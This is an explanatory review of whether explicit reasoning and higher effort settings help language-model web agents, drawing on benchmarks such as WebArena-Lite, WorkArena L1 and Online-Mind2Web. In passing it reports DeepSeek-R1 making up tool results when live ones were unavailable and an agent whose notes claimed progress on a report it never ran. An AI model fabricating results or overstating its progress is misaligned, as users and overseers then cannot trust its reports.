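# Does explicit chain-of-thought reasoning make language models better at multi-turn web tasks?

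## What does it mean for a web agent to think before it acts?

A web agent is a language model that completes tasks in a browser. The model receives a web page, replies with one command, such as a click or some text to type, and then receives the resulting page. People give these agents chores like filling in a form, ordering an item, looking up a sales figure or changing an account setting.

Chain-of-thought reasoning is text in which a model works through a problem before giving an answer. On a mathematics problem, the model reasons and then answers once. A web agent has to choose an action on every page, often ten or more times in one task, and each action changes the input for the next one. Evidence that reasoning helps with mathematics therefore doesn't settle whether it helps with web tasks. Researchers also use the word "thinking" for several things, and they measure success in ways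 that aren't interchangeable.

### The loop and its formal description

A turn, or step, is one pass through the cycle of page, optional thought and command. The cycle repeats until the agent issues a command to stop or runs out of steps. The observation is the page as the agent receives it. It can be the page's HTML code, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact text list of the page's elements with their roles and labels. The format greatly affects how much text the model has to process. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with both text formats. OpenAI's gpt-5.1 received about 6,700 tokens (word fragments) per step with the accessibility tree and about 56,700 with HTML.

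Researchers usually write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The version that Enomoto and colleagues use has six parts:

- S, the set of states. A state is the full condition of the website at one moment.
- A, the set of actions open to the agent: clicking, typing, scrolling, going back and so on.
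- O, the set of observations.
- P, the transition function, which gives the next state from the current state and action: s′ = P(s, a).
- Ω, the observation function, which gives what the agent sees of that state: o′ = Ω(s′).
- R, the reward, which scores the run when it ends.

The agent is a policy, π(a | x), which assigns a probability to each action a given the model's prompt x. The prompt contains the task, the current observation, and whatever record the software keeps of earlier pages and actions.

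*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) treats state transitions as deterministic, because each website's code determines what a click does. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao et al., 2025), which trains web agents by reinforcement learning, gives a reward of 1 at the end for success and 0 for anything else. An agent that gets fourteen clicks right and then fails on the fifteenth therefore receives 0, the same as an agent that never leaves the first page.

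The gap between S and O is what makes the process *partially* observable. In WebArena an observation consists of the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the tab in focus, and the experimenter can trim that content to the part that fits on the screen. The state also includes the databases beneath the site, the pages the agent has not opened, and whether the last form actually saved. Wei and colleagues give the example of an agent that logs out of an account and then has to edit that account's profile. Logging out has changed what later clicks can reach, and an agent that assumes it still has access will issue actions that fail. (They call the HTML itself the "state", so the vocabulary varies from paper to paper.)

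A thought has an odd place in this scheme. It is not an action: the website never receives it, and it leaves the state exactly as it was. The model writes a thought z from its prompt, and then an action from the prompt and the thought together:

π(z, a | x) = π(z | x) · π(a | x, z)

So the text of a thought can affect success in only two ways. It can shift the probabilities of the next action. If the software keeps old thoughts in the prompt, which is called retention, the thought can also shift the probabilities of later actions.

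### One task, three amounts of thought

One task on a shop's admin site is to answer the question "What are the top-3 best-selling products in Jan 2023?" *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what an agent might see during this task, the shop's product catalogue as an accessibility tree. The tree lists links to Sales, Catalog, Customers, Reports and a few other sections, each with a number that the agent uses to click it. It shows no sales ranking. Clicking Reports opens a menu of further categories, including Sales, Customers and Products. Clicking the Filters button only changes which products the catalogue lists, and going back leads to a dashboard with some summary figures. The agent has to pick Reports before it can see what Reports contains.

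Wei and colleagues show the first two turns of this task for two of their trained agents. One writes a single line before each action, while the other, which had learned from longer reasoning, writes a paragraph or more. An agent that wrote no thoughts would reply with only the command.

| | Before the first click | Before the second click |
|---|---|---|
| No thought | Nothing | Nothing |
| One-line thought | "the 'REPORTS' section on the left sidebar" | "the 'Bestsellers' report option under the 'Products' section" |
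| Long thought | Restates the goal, sets aside a dashboard table that shows one yoga strap, and predicts that Reports will lead to rankings by period | Recalls the earlier click, finds Bestsellers under Products, rules out Orders and Tax, and predicts a list by quantity or revenue |
| Command | Click element 7 | Click element 27 |

Both agents click the same two elements and later finish the task. The one-line thoughts barely count as reasoning, since they name a target but give no reason for choosing it. The first of these thoughts and its command also appear word for word among the worked examples in the agents' standing instructions. Two more of those examples choose "Month" in a Period menu and type 01/01/2023 as a start date, which covers much of the rest of the task. The comparison shows what thoughts of different lengths look like, but it isn't evidence that either length helps.

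The later turns leave more room for error. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) list the remaining steps in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*: set the period to Month, enter the first and last days of January, run the report, and check that it has three rows. In their runs, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 failed this task when it had to find the route itself and completed it when the prompt included the route. On a similar task, a sales report for February, the agent entered the right dates but stopped without running the report. The notes it wrote after every action recorded substantial progress.

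### Four meanings of "thinking"

The simplest meaning is a prompted thought, where the experimenter adds an instruction to reason before acting but doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Zhou and colleagues compared a prompt that asked directly for the next action with one that asked for reasoning first. Wei and colleagues use a thinking format, which asks for an "internal monologue" inside marked tags, followed by the action. For the comparison, they delete the instruction to write the monologue.

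A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce long reasoning before it answers, whether or not the user can see that reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B are examples. A reasoning model and a general-purpose model, such as o3 and GPT-4o, can differ in many ways besides reasoning, so a comparison between them may reflect those differences too.

Many reasoning models also have an effort setting that controls how much they think. Enomoto and colleagues ran gpt-5.1 at "low" and "high" effort, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with budgets of 128 and 16,384 thinking tokens. This changes the amount of reasoning while keeping the weights fixed. Even the lower settings allow some thinking, so these comparisons provide little evidence about how the models would perform with none.

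Finally, thoughts can go into the training data. Recorded demonstrations of web tasks usually contain pages and actions but little or no reasoning, so researchers have a model write the reasoning afterwards. Wei and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the user's goal, the history, the current page and the next recorded action, and asked it to explain the choice in the first person, "as if the decision is being made in real time". Zhang and colleagues also supplied the alternative actions, with the result of each. They discarded explanations that argued for the wrong action, which left 3,190 examples from 7,044 recorded steps. In both cases the model had the answer when it wrote the reasoning, but an agent trained on this text has to produce its reasoning without the answer.

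Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. If o3 beats GPT-4o, GPT-4o wouldn't necessarily improve when told to think, and if high effort helps gpt-5.1, that is little evidence about a small model trained on somebody else's explanations. The categories also overlap within single experiments. Wei and colleagues tested o4-mini, a reasoning model, with and without the thinking format, but deleting an instruction from the prompt doesn't undo the model's training to reason, so the o4-mini test compares two ways of prompting a model that thinks in both cases.

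### How benchmarks measure success

Most of the evidence comes from a few benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks, built from 241 templates, on self-hosted copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's admin system, plus a map and an encyclopedia. When a task asks a question, an automatic checker compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, either by matching text or by asking a language model whether the two mean the same. A program checks the other tasks by inspecting the resulting page or the site's database. Computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of the tasks, while the best GPT-4 agent of 2023 completed 14.41%. The top entry on Steel.dev's public leaderboard, from February 2026, scored 74.3%.

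WebArena-Lite is a smaller version of WebArena that came out with *VisualAgentBench* (2024), a collection of tests for models that handle images. It keeps 165 of the WebArena tasks for testing, including the best-sellers question, leaves the other 647 for training, and scores agents the same way. Each test task is worth 0.6 of a percentage point, and sampling error on a success rate of 40% is about 7.5 points in either direction, so small differences between two agents mean little unless they recur elsewhere.

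The checkers make mistakes too. Gan and colleagues manually reviewed GPT 5.5's failures on WebArena-Lite and found that the checker had rejected some real successes, often over formatting. Counting these successes adds 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points to the score, depending on the set-up. Because they reviewed only failures, their corrections could only raise scores, and they don't estimate how often the checker passes a run it should fail. *WebArena Verified*, a re-audit of all 812 tasks, replaces the crude text matching with stricter comparisons and checks the site's stored data when a task should have changed it. Checker errors matter when testing whether reasoning helps, because a prompt that asks for reasoning may also change how an agent words its final answer.

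WorkArena L1 tests agents on office chores in ServiceNow, a commercial workplace platform: filling in forms, filtering and sorting lists, reading charts, and ordering items from a catalogue. It has 330 tasks, ten variations of each of 33 types. Each run either succeeds or fails, and Enomoto and colleagues counted any run that needed more than 15 steps as a failure in their experiments.

WebShop is a simulated store with 1.18 million real Amazon products and 12,087 written shopping requests, according to Steel.dev's *WebShop* page. The agent must find and buy a product that fits a request, and its reward depends on how many of the requested attributes the product has. Papers therefore often report both an average score, which includes partial credit, and a success rate, which counts only full matches. The two can differ widely. For example, Zhang and colleagues list GPT-4o with a score of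 31.8 and a success rate of 23.7%.

Online-Mind2Web is the only one of these benchmarks that sends agents to live public websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced its 300 tasks across 136 sites and graded them by the number of steps a person needs, as easy (up to five), medium (six to ten) or hard (eleven or more). Human annotators or a language model called WebJudge assess each run from its screenshots and actions. WebJudge agrees with the humans about 85% of the time. Live sites are closer to real use, but they change. When the team sampled 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web dataset, 47% were impossible to carry out or had an outdated reference solution.

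In all five of these benchmarks, the agent's actions affect what it sees next. Mind2Web itself and a similar dataset, WebLINX, instead use stored copies of pages from human demonstrations. As *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes, the agent sees one step of a demonstration and has to predict the action the human took. Suppose the human in the best-sellers task clicked Reports, but the agent goes back to the dashboard first and opens Reports from there. On a working site, it would lose one turn and could still finish the task. Against the recording, its action is marked wrong. The next test item starts from the human's page regardless of what the agent did, so the agent gets no credit for a thought that would have helped it recover from a bad click. These scores can therefore show whether thinking improves the choice of a single action, but not whether it helps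 an agent finish a task.

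## Do reasoning models do better on web tasks than general-purpose models?

In 2025 the strongest reasoning models usually did better, but the size of their lead depended on which models researchers compared and on the software connecting them to the browser. The statement "Reasoning models are better web agents" comes from WebAgent-R1, where Wei and colleagues list scores for eight models on the 165 test tasks of WebArena-Lite. None of the eight had extra training for these tasks. Two small general-purpose models scored below 9%. The other six did as follows, in percent:

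| Model | Type | Forum | Code hosting | Shop admin | Map | Shop | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 10.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 10.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o-Turbo | General | 10.5 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 17.6 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 15.8 | 33.3 | 25.7 | 15.4 | 20.0 | 22.4 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 47.4 | 43.3 | 45.7 | 26.9 | 28.9 | 36.9 |
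| o3 | Reasoning | 36.8 | 46.7 | 45.7 | 38.5 | 33.3 | 39.4 |

The three reasoning models have the three highest totals. o3 beat GPT-4o on every site, with leads ranging from 18.5 points on maps to 36.7 on code hosting. QwQ-32B's lead over Qwen2.5-32B is less consistent: it completed four more tasks on the code-hosting site, one or two more on three other sites, and one fewer on maps. GPT-4o-Turbo did better on maps than two of the three reasoning models. But each site has few tasks. The forum percentages are consistent with a set of 19 tasks, so o4-mini's ten-point lead over o3 there amounts to two tasks.

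The totals have sampling error too. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n tasks, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

QwQ-32B completed 37 tasks and Qwen2.5-32B completed 28. That is a gap of 5.5 points with a standard error of 4.4, or about one and a quarter standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. o3 completed 65 tasks and GPT-4o completed 23, a gap of 25.5 points and more than five standard errors, which is far too large to be luck. (The formula treats the two runs as independent samples. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but the table has only totals.)

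Only the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is convincing, but it is harder to interpret than the gap between Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, which both come from Alibaba and are the same size. OpenAI has not disclosed the size or training data of GPT-4o or o3, and o3 is almost a year newer.

Wei and colleagues think the reasoning models' advantage is "likely due to their ability to decompose high-level goals" and to spell out how the page is changing. Their table contains only success rates, so it doesn't test this. They also suggest that untrained models score low because they don't understand HTML and website behaviour well enough. As evidence, they note that models with 3 and 8 billion weights both reached about 20% after imitating recorded demonstrations. If familiarity with web pages is the main limit on performance, o3 may lead partly because it was trained on more of them.

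### What else differs between the models

The scores may not all come from the same experiment. For each baseline, Wei and colleagues report the higher of their own result and the one in an earlier paper on WebRL, another method for training web agents. The GPT-4o and GPT-4o-Turbo scores seem to come from the earlier paper. Their map scores, 20.0% and 36.7%, are possible with 30 tasks but not with 26, while those of o3, o4-mini and the two Alibaba models all fit 26. o3 and o4-mini are almost certainly too new to have been in the earlier paper, so the comparison with the largest gap probably uses results from two different teams.

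Taking the higher of two results should slightly favour the older models, since they had two chances at a good score. A difference in prompts could matter much more. When Wei and colleagues removed the thinking format from o4-mini's prompt, its success rate fell from 36.9% to 15.9%, two points above GPT-4o's. They don't report the same comparison for GPT-4o.

Web-specific training can also raise scores as much as switching from a general-purpose model to a reasoning model. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 6.1% to 33.9% after learning to imitate demonstrations and then training with reinforcement learning. That gain of 27.8 points is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-4o and o3. The trained model writes about one line before each click, so it improved this much without becoming a reasoning model in the usual sense. Llama 3.1 8B reached 44.8% with similar training, above o3's 39.4%, though only by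 about one standard error. Both small models had a large advantage over o3 because they had practised on 647 other tasks from the same websites.

Comparing models of the same age reduces the confounding. OpenAI released o3, o4-mini and the general-purpose GPT-4.1 in April 2025. A team at Princeton ran all three on the 300 live-site tasks of Online-Mind2Web using SeeAct, a program that passes pages to the model and carries out its commands. o3 completed 39.00% of the tasks, o4-mini 32.00% and GPT-4.1 30.33%. o3's lead over GPT-4.1 is 8.7 points, a little over two standard errors, and o4-mini's is 1.7 points, or five tasks. The same two reasoning models beat GPT-4o by much more on WebArena-Lite, 25.5 and 23 points, although the benchmark and software also differ.

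The ranking also changes with the program that controls the browser. On Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, tie at 29.00% when they run in Browser Use, an open-source alternative to SeeAct. The o3 run cost $371.59 and the Gemini run cost $8.83. With SeeAct, o3 beat Gemini by 12 points.

Reasoning models did better on AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web research questions. In Princeton's results, again with Browser Use, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 23.84% and the general-purpose GPT-4.1 scored 17.39%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 8.75%, against 2.03% for its general-purpose V3. R1's lead is large in relative terms, but both DeepSeek models failed nearly everything.

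### LaRMA: eight models in a simulated shop

In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) compared three general-purpose models with five reasoning models. Their test suite, LaRMA, has nine kinds of task covering tool use, planning and problem solving. The only web task is a set of 55 shopping requests from WebShop, and they counted a purchase as correct only if it earned the full reward.

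The agents alternated between a written thought and an action, a method called ReAct, and the prompt normally included a few worked examples. The researchers repeated the test without examples for five of the models. In a third version, called Reflexion, the agent received feedback on its attempt, wrote a critique and tried again, for up to five rounds. The shares of correct purchases, in percent, were:

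| Model | Type | With examples | Without examples | After feedback and retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 70.9 | 81.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | General | 81.8 | 67.3 | 98.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 70.9 | 36.4 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 78.2 | 69.1 | 98.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | Reasoning | 76.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | 76.4 | – | 94.5 |
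| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning | 14.5 | – | 21.8 |
| GLM-Zero | Reasoning | 27.3 | – | 54.5 |

GPT-4o came first in the standard test, two purchases ahead of DeepSeek-R1. With only 55 requests, the standard error on a difference between two of the better models is about 8 points, so the top six are hard to separate. The average for each type depends on two bad results. The five reasoning models average 54.5% and the general-purpose models 74.5%, but without QwQ-32B-Preview and GLM-Zero the reasoning average rises to 77.0%. Zhou, Tie and colleagues attribute those two models' failures to their architecture, but they ran no test of that. (QwQ-32B-Preview is an earlier model than the QwQ-32B in WebAgent-R1.)

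Removing the examples changed the order of the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 39 correct purchases to 20, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 42 to 46. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning models depend less on examples because they can work out the procedure themselves. The Claude results fit that explanation, although Claude 3.7 is also newer. Llama is a counterexample, since it is a general-purpose model and made six more correct purchases without the examples.

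Zhou, Tie and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for some reasoning models on PlanBench, a set of text planning problems with no web pages. DeepSeek-R1 produced a correct plan 93.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20.0% for GPT-4o. Yet GPT-4o did at least as well on WebShop. One possible reason is that most WebShop purchases require little planning because they follow the same route (search, open a product, choose the options, buy). On a tool-calling test, also outside the browser, DeepSeek-R1 scored 16.2% and GPT-4o 89.2%, apparently because DeepSeek-R1 made up results when live ones were unavailable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.5% on that test, so this isn't a fault of reasoning models in general.

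LaRMA also includes a small comparison of different prompts on the same models. Three of the four models bought the right product more often when the prompt asked for actions without written thoughts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most, with nine more correct purchases, while DeepSeek-R1 made four fewer.

All the WebShop numbers call for some caution. LaRMA reports a success rate of 81.8% for GPT-4o, or 67.3% without examples, but Zhang and colleagues report 23.7% for the same model. The two teams evidently set up the benchmark very differently, and the resulting gap in scores is far larger than any gap between the better models in LaRMA.

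### Where web agents stand in late 2026

Scores are now far above anything in the 2025 comparisons. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 93.0% and ABP, an agent that runs Claude Opus 4.6, at 90.53%. GPT-5, from August 2025, had reached 42.33% in the Princeton tests. Some of the increase may come from grading, since Steel.dev warns that the entries use different judges. If those judges disagree with people as often as WebJudge does, on about 15% of runs, differences among scores above 90% mean very little.

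Models' scores still differ on harder web tests. The company behind the Browser Use program has its own benchmark of 100 tasks on live websites, with multi-step navigation, forms, PDFs and downloads. In Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 80.0% of the tasks, 12 points more than second-place GPT-5.5. The run cost $580.87.

The laboratories now put more weight on tests of general computer use. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has no score for WebArena or Online-Mind2Web, but it includes BrowseComp, which asks for short facts that are hard to find online. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, and the three other models with a score, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, got between 87.4% and 90.8%, so that test is nearly saturated too. On OSWorld-Verified, an older test of desktop software, leading models had already scored between 78.7% and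 85.4% by June, according to a table by R&D World (2026).

OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. It has 108 long tasks that mix websites with office programs and files, such as filing an expense claim, and they take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The partial score is the share of checkpoints an agent reaches, while the strict score counts only tasks with every checkpoint passed. Steel.dev's OSWorld 2.0 table includes these results:

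| Model | Partial score | Strict score | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google, offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, maximum effort |

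The exact ranking is unreliable because the conditions differed, but even the best agents leave most of these tasks unfinished. More time per task doesn't explain the recent progress. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

### One model with an effort setting

None of these results compares a reasoning model with a general-purpose one, because the leading laboratories no longer divide their main models that way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Anthropic sells its top model under two names, but *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are "the same underlying model" with different safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for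 version 5.1 describes the same arrangement.

Buyers and testers instead choose how much a model thinks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 "at their top effort settings". Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, a coding leaderboard, lists entries such as "Claude Opus 5.5 (max)" and "GPT 6 Astra (high)". Some Chinese models appear to have a simpler on/off switch, since Steel.dev's notes describe Kimi 2.6 as running with "reasoning enabled" and Qwen 3.7-Plus in "thinking mode".

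Someone setting up a web agent today therefore has to decide how much thinking to allow a given model. The laboratories' headline scores are little help. OpenAI reports "the maximum at any effort" for each test, so the 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much worse the model would do with less thinking, or whether the highest setting scored best.

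## What happens when the same model thinks more or less?

On WorkArena L1, the test of office tasks in ServiceNow, every model that researchers ran at two effort settings scored 4 to 26 percentage points higher at the higher setting. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live public websites, the average gain was under one point. Both results mostly compare a model with itself. This avoids the main problem with comparing o3 and GPT-4o, because size, age and training data can't explain a difference when the weights are the same.

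### What still changes along with the thinking

A model may do similar amounts of thinking at different effort settings, because a token budget only caps each reply and the model may stop far short of the cap. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote a median of 420 thinking tokens per turn with a budget of 32,000 and 387 with a budget of 4,000. Comparing success at those two settings would reveal almost nothing about the effect of thinking.

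A model with reasoning switched off can still reason in its visible output. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorts what agents do on each turn into eight kinds of activity, such as planning, retrieving and interpreting. Visible interpretation was most common with reasoning disabled, and it became less common in all five sets of tasks when reasoning effort rose from none to low.

Less thinking per turn can also mean more turns. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked at agent tasks outside the browser that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna solved at every reasoning setting. The model averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much as the low-effort runs because every call reprocesses the history of the run so far.

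A model that doesn't think first may also format a command in a way that the browser software can't read, and the task then fails even if the model chose a sensible action. Finally, models pick their words partly at random, so two runs at the same setting will succeed on somewhat different tasks.

### An early test with GPT-3.5

The first comparison of this kind on WebArena dates from 2023, before reasoning models existed. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reason before acting, its success rate rose from 6.41% to 8.75%, which on 812 tasks means 71 successes instead of 52. That is about 1.8 standard errors, so the gain is probably real but not certain, and the agent still failed on more than nine tasks in ten. (*Thinking vs. Doing* later found a larger gain from a chain-of-thought prompt, from 14.76% to 23.81%.)

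### Higher effort on WorkArena L1

The largest gains come from Enomoto and colleagues, who ran four reasoning models at two settings each on the 330 tasks of WorkArena L1. They also ran two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B, one trained to follow instructions directly ("Instruct") and one trained to reason first ("Thinking"). The success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Change in thinking | With accessibility tree | With HTML |
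|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Low to high effort | 49.1 → 55.8 | 57.9 → 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Budget of 128 to 16,384 tokens | 28.5 → 45.5 | 34.5 → 56.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Low to high effort | 33.6 → 46.7 | 24.8 → 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low to high effort | 20.0 → 46.4 | 18.2 → 27.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Instruct to Thinking | 22.7 → 33.2 | 25.5 → 26.1 |

With accessibility trees, GPT-5.1 gained 6.7 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. The other four gains are at least three standard errors each. These standard errors are a little too small, because an agent that can't do one variation of a WorkArena task will often fail the other nine. Even so, sampling error can't plausibly explain gains of 13 to 26 points.

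OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models show how much reasoning effort can matter relative to model size. The 120-billion-parameter model led the 20-billion-parameter one by 13.6 points at low effort, but the two scored nearly the same at high effort. The smaller model at high effort beat the larger one at low effort by almost 13 points.

The Qwen comparison is less controlled than the others because Alibaba trained the two versions separately. They have different weights, and some of the 10.5-point gain may come from other differences in training.

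### Why HTML can help or waste the extra thinking

Enomoto and colleagues conclude that more thinking increases the benefit of giving the agent HTML. The results for GPT-5.1 and Gemini fit this. With higher effort, GPT-5.1 gained 6.7 points with accessibility trees and 15.4 with HTML, and Gemini gained 17.0 and 22.2. But two other models gained more with trees. With more thinking, gpt-oss-20b gained 26.4 points with trees and 9.4 with HTML, and Qwen3-VL-30B gained 10.5 with trees and 0.6 (two tasks) with HTML.

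To test whether the input really changes the effect of effort, subtract one gain from the other:

(HTML, high − HTML, low) − (tree, high − tree, low)

The difference between the two gains is +8.7 points for GPT-5.1, +5.2 for Gemini and −17.0 for gpt-oss-20b. Its standard error is about 5 points, larger than that of either gain, so the GPT-5.1 and Gemini results are inconclusive. The gpt-oss-20b result is about three and a half standard errors from zero, so the strongest evidence in the table is that HTML can cancel much of the benefit of thinking for a small model.

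Errors in choosing page elements may explain part of this. Enomoto and colleagues counted the commands that the browser rejected. When Gemini had a budget of 128 tokens, switching from trees to HTML greatly increased the number of commands naming nonexistent elements. With 16,384 tokens, it largely avoided that increase. GPT-5.1 made about as many of these errors with either kind of input. Switching to HTML substantially increased the errors for gpt-oss-20b even at high effort, so thinking didn't make up for its trouble with very long pages.

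HTML also gives models useful information to reason about. The version in this experiment showed which elements lay on top of others, among other layout information, and all the models had fewer clicks blocked by overlapping elements. GPT-5.1 at high effort gained most from HTML on filtering and sorting lists. gpt-oss-20b at high effort lost 18.8 points by switching to HTML, and its largest loss, 11.2 points, was on ordering items from the catalogue. The researchers didn't test whether the gains disappeared without the layout information, so its role remains a hypothesis.

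### Choosing where to search

Some models can run with thinking on or off using the same weights. *AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026) tested one of these, DeepSeek-V3.2, on finding the right pages for 354 search queries. The user's agent sends requests to other agents instead of using a browser. Each of these agents searches the documents of one website, and the user's agent then returns a ranked list of pages. The 100 websites have 18.4 million documents in total.

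The main measure, N@3, is short for normalised discounted cumulative gain at rank 3. It gives credit for relevant pages among the first three results, and more credit the higher they appear. If rel₁, rel₂ and rel₃ are the relevance of those results, then

DCG@3 = rel₁/log₂2 + rel₂/log₂3 + rel₃/log₂4

and N@3 is this sum divided by the highest value that any ranking could achieve. For a query with one right page, the score is 1 if that page comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.5 if it comes third and 0 otherwise. The benchmark reports the average over all queries, multiplied by 100.

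With thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 12.26 to 33.42, and the share of right pages that made the top three rose from 13.28% to 39.27%. If each query has one right page, as seems likely from the figures, that page made the top three for 139 queries with thinking and 47 without.

Zhong and colleagues also tried three simpler arrangements, which help to show what the thinking was for:

| Arrangement | N@3 without thinking | N@3 with thinking |
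|---|---|---|
| The model searches one index of all the documents | 49.37 | 49.02 |
| Software picks websites by text similarity and searches them | 32.99 | 33.98 |
| The model picks websites and software searches them | 20.09 | 34.98 |
| The model picks websites and queries their agents | 12.26 | 33.42 |

Thinking made a large difference only when the model had to pick the websites. It picked about as well as a simple similarity score when it thought first, and worse than that score when it didn't. The near-tripling is therefore due to a very poor starting point as well as to the reasoning. Searching a single index still worked much better than any other arrangement.

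Some of the gain may also come from better formatting. In tests of two Qwen3 models, the thinking versions sent fewer requests that the software couldn't parse. A model that stops making such errors will score higher even if it is no better at deciding where to look.

Thinking also helped on question answering, where the agent that queried other agents got 16 of 53 questions right instead of 9, a gap of only about 1.6 standard errors. On long research reports, the effects were small and mixed.

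### Little or no gain on live websites

The Princeton scores for o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 on live websites are part of a larger project that also varied reasoning effort. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested three Claude models with reasoning off and with a 4,096-token budget, and o4-mini at low and high effort. Higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons across nine benchmarks, most of which test coding, science or customer service.

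The paper's abstract describes this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but 4 of the 21 are ties. In the detailed results, accuracy fell in 17 comparisons and rose in 15. Falls and rises would be about equally common if effort had no effect, so the count is weak evidence that thinking does harm.

Twelve of the comparisons are on benchmarks that the project classes as web navigation. Online-Mind2Web is the closest to ordinary browser work. The others are AssistantBench and GAIA, which has general questions that need web search and other tools. The scores with less and more thinking, in percent, were:

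| Benchmark and software | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, SeeAct | 28.3 → 30.3 | 36.7 → 36.7 | – | 31.7 → 32.0 |
| Online-Mind2Web, Browser Use | 38.3 → 39.3 | 40.0 → 39.3 | – | 18.3 → 20.0 |
| AssistantBench, Browser Use | 16.7 → 13.1 | – | 7.3 → 13.8 | 28.1 → 23.8 |
| GAIA, Open Deep Research | 37.0 → 35.8 | – | 28.5 → 25.4 | 47.9 → 55.8 |

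Accuracy rose in six of the twelve comparisons, fell in five and didn't change in one. None of the differences is larger than 1.5 standard errors. The AssistantBench results are especially uninformative because the team used only 33 of its tasks.

The six Online-Mind2Web comparisons are more informative because each covers 300 tasks. The average gain is 0.7 points with a standard error of about 1.5, so an average gain much above 4 points is unlikely. Higher effort also usually cost more. For o4-mini in SeeAct, the cost rose from $162.36 to $228.98, with only one more success.

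On GAIA, the surrounding software can matter a lot. The team also ran some models with a general-purpose agent program, outside the 36 comparisons. With that program, higher effort raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56.4% to 64.2% and lowered o4-mini from 58.2% to 54.5%, the reverse of the changes in Open Deep Research. Claude Opus 4 rose from 30.3% to 64.8%, far more than chance would explain. But it scored 57.6% without thinking in Open Deep Research, so something other than a lack of reasoning may have caused the 30.3% score.

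Most of these scores come from single runs because repeating them was too expensive. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

### Tasks that higher effort loses

A model can score higher on average at high effort and still fail some tasks that it solved at low effort. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues looked for such tasks across eight models. They used mathematics, science, command-line and coding tasks, but no web tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about web agents.

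Models usually failed at high effort on some tasks that they had solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, this was true of all eight models when comparing their lowest and highest settings. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

Much of this could be random variation, because each agent attempted each task only once per setting. Suppose that a task has the same probability of success, p, at both settings. The chance of solving it in the first run and failing it in the second is

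p(1 − p)

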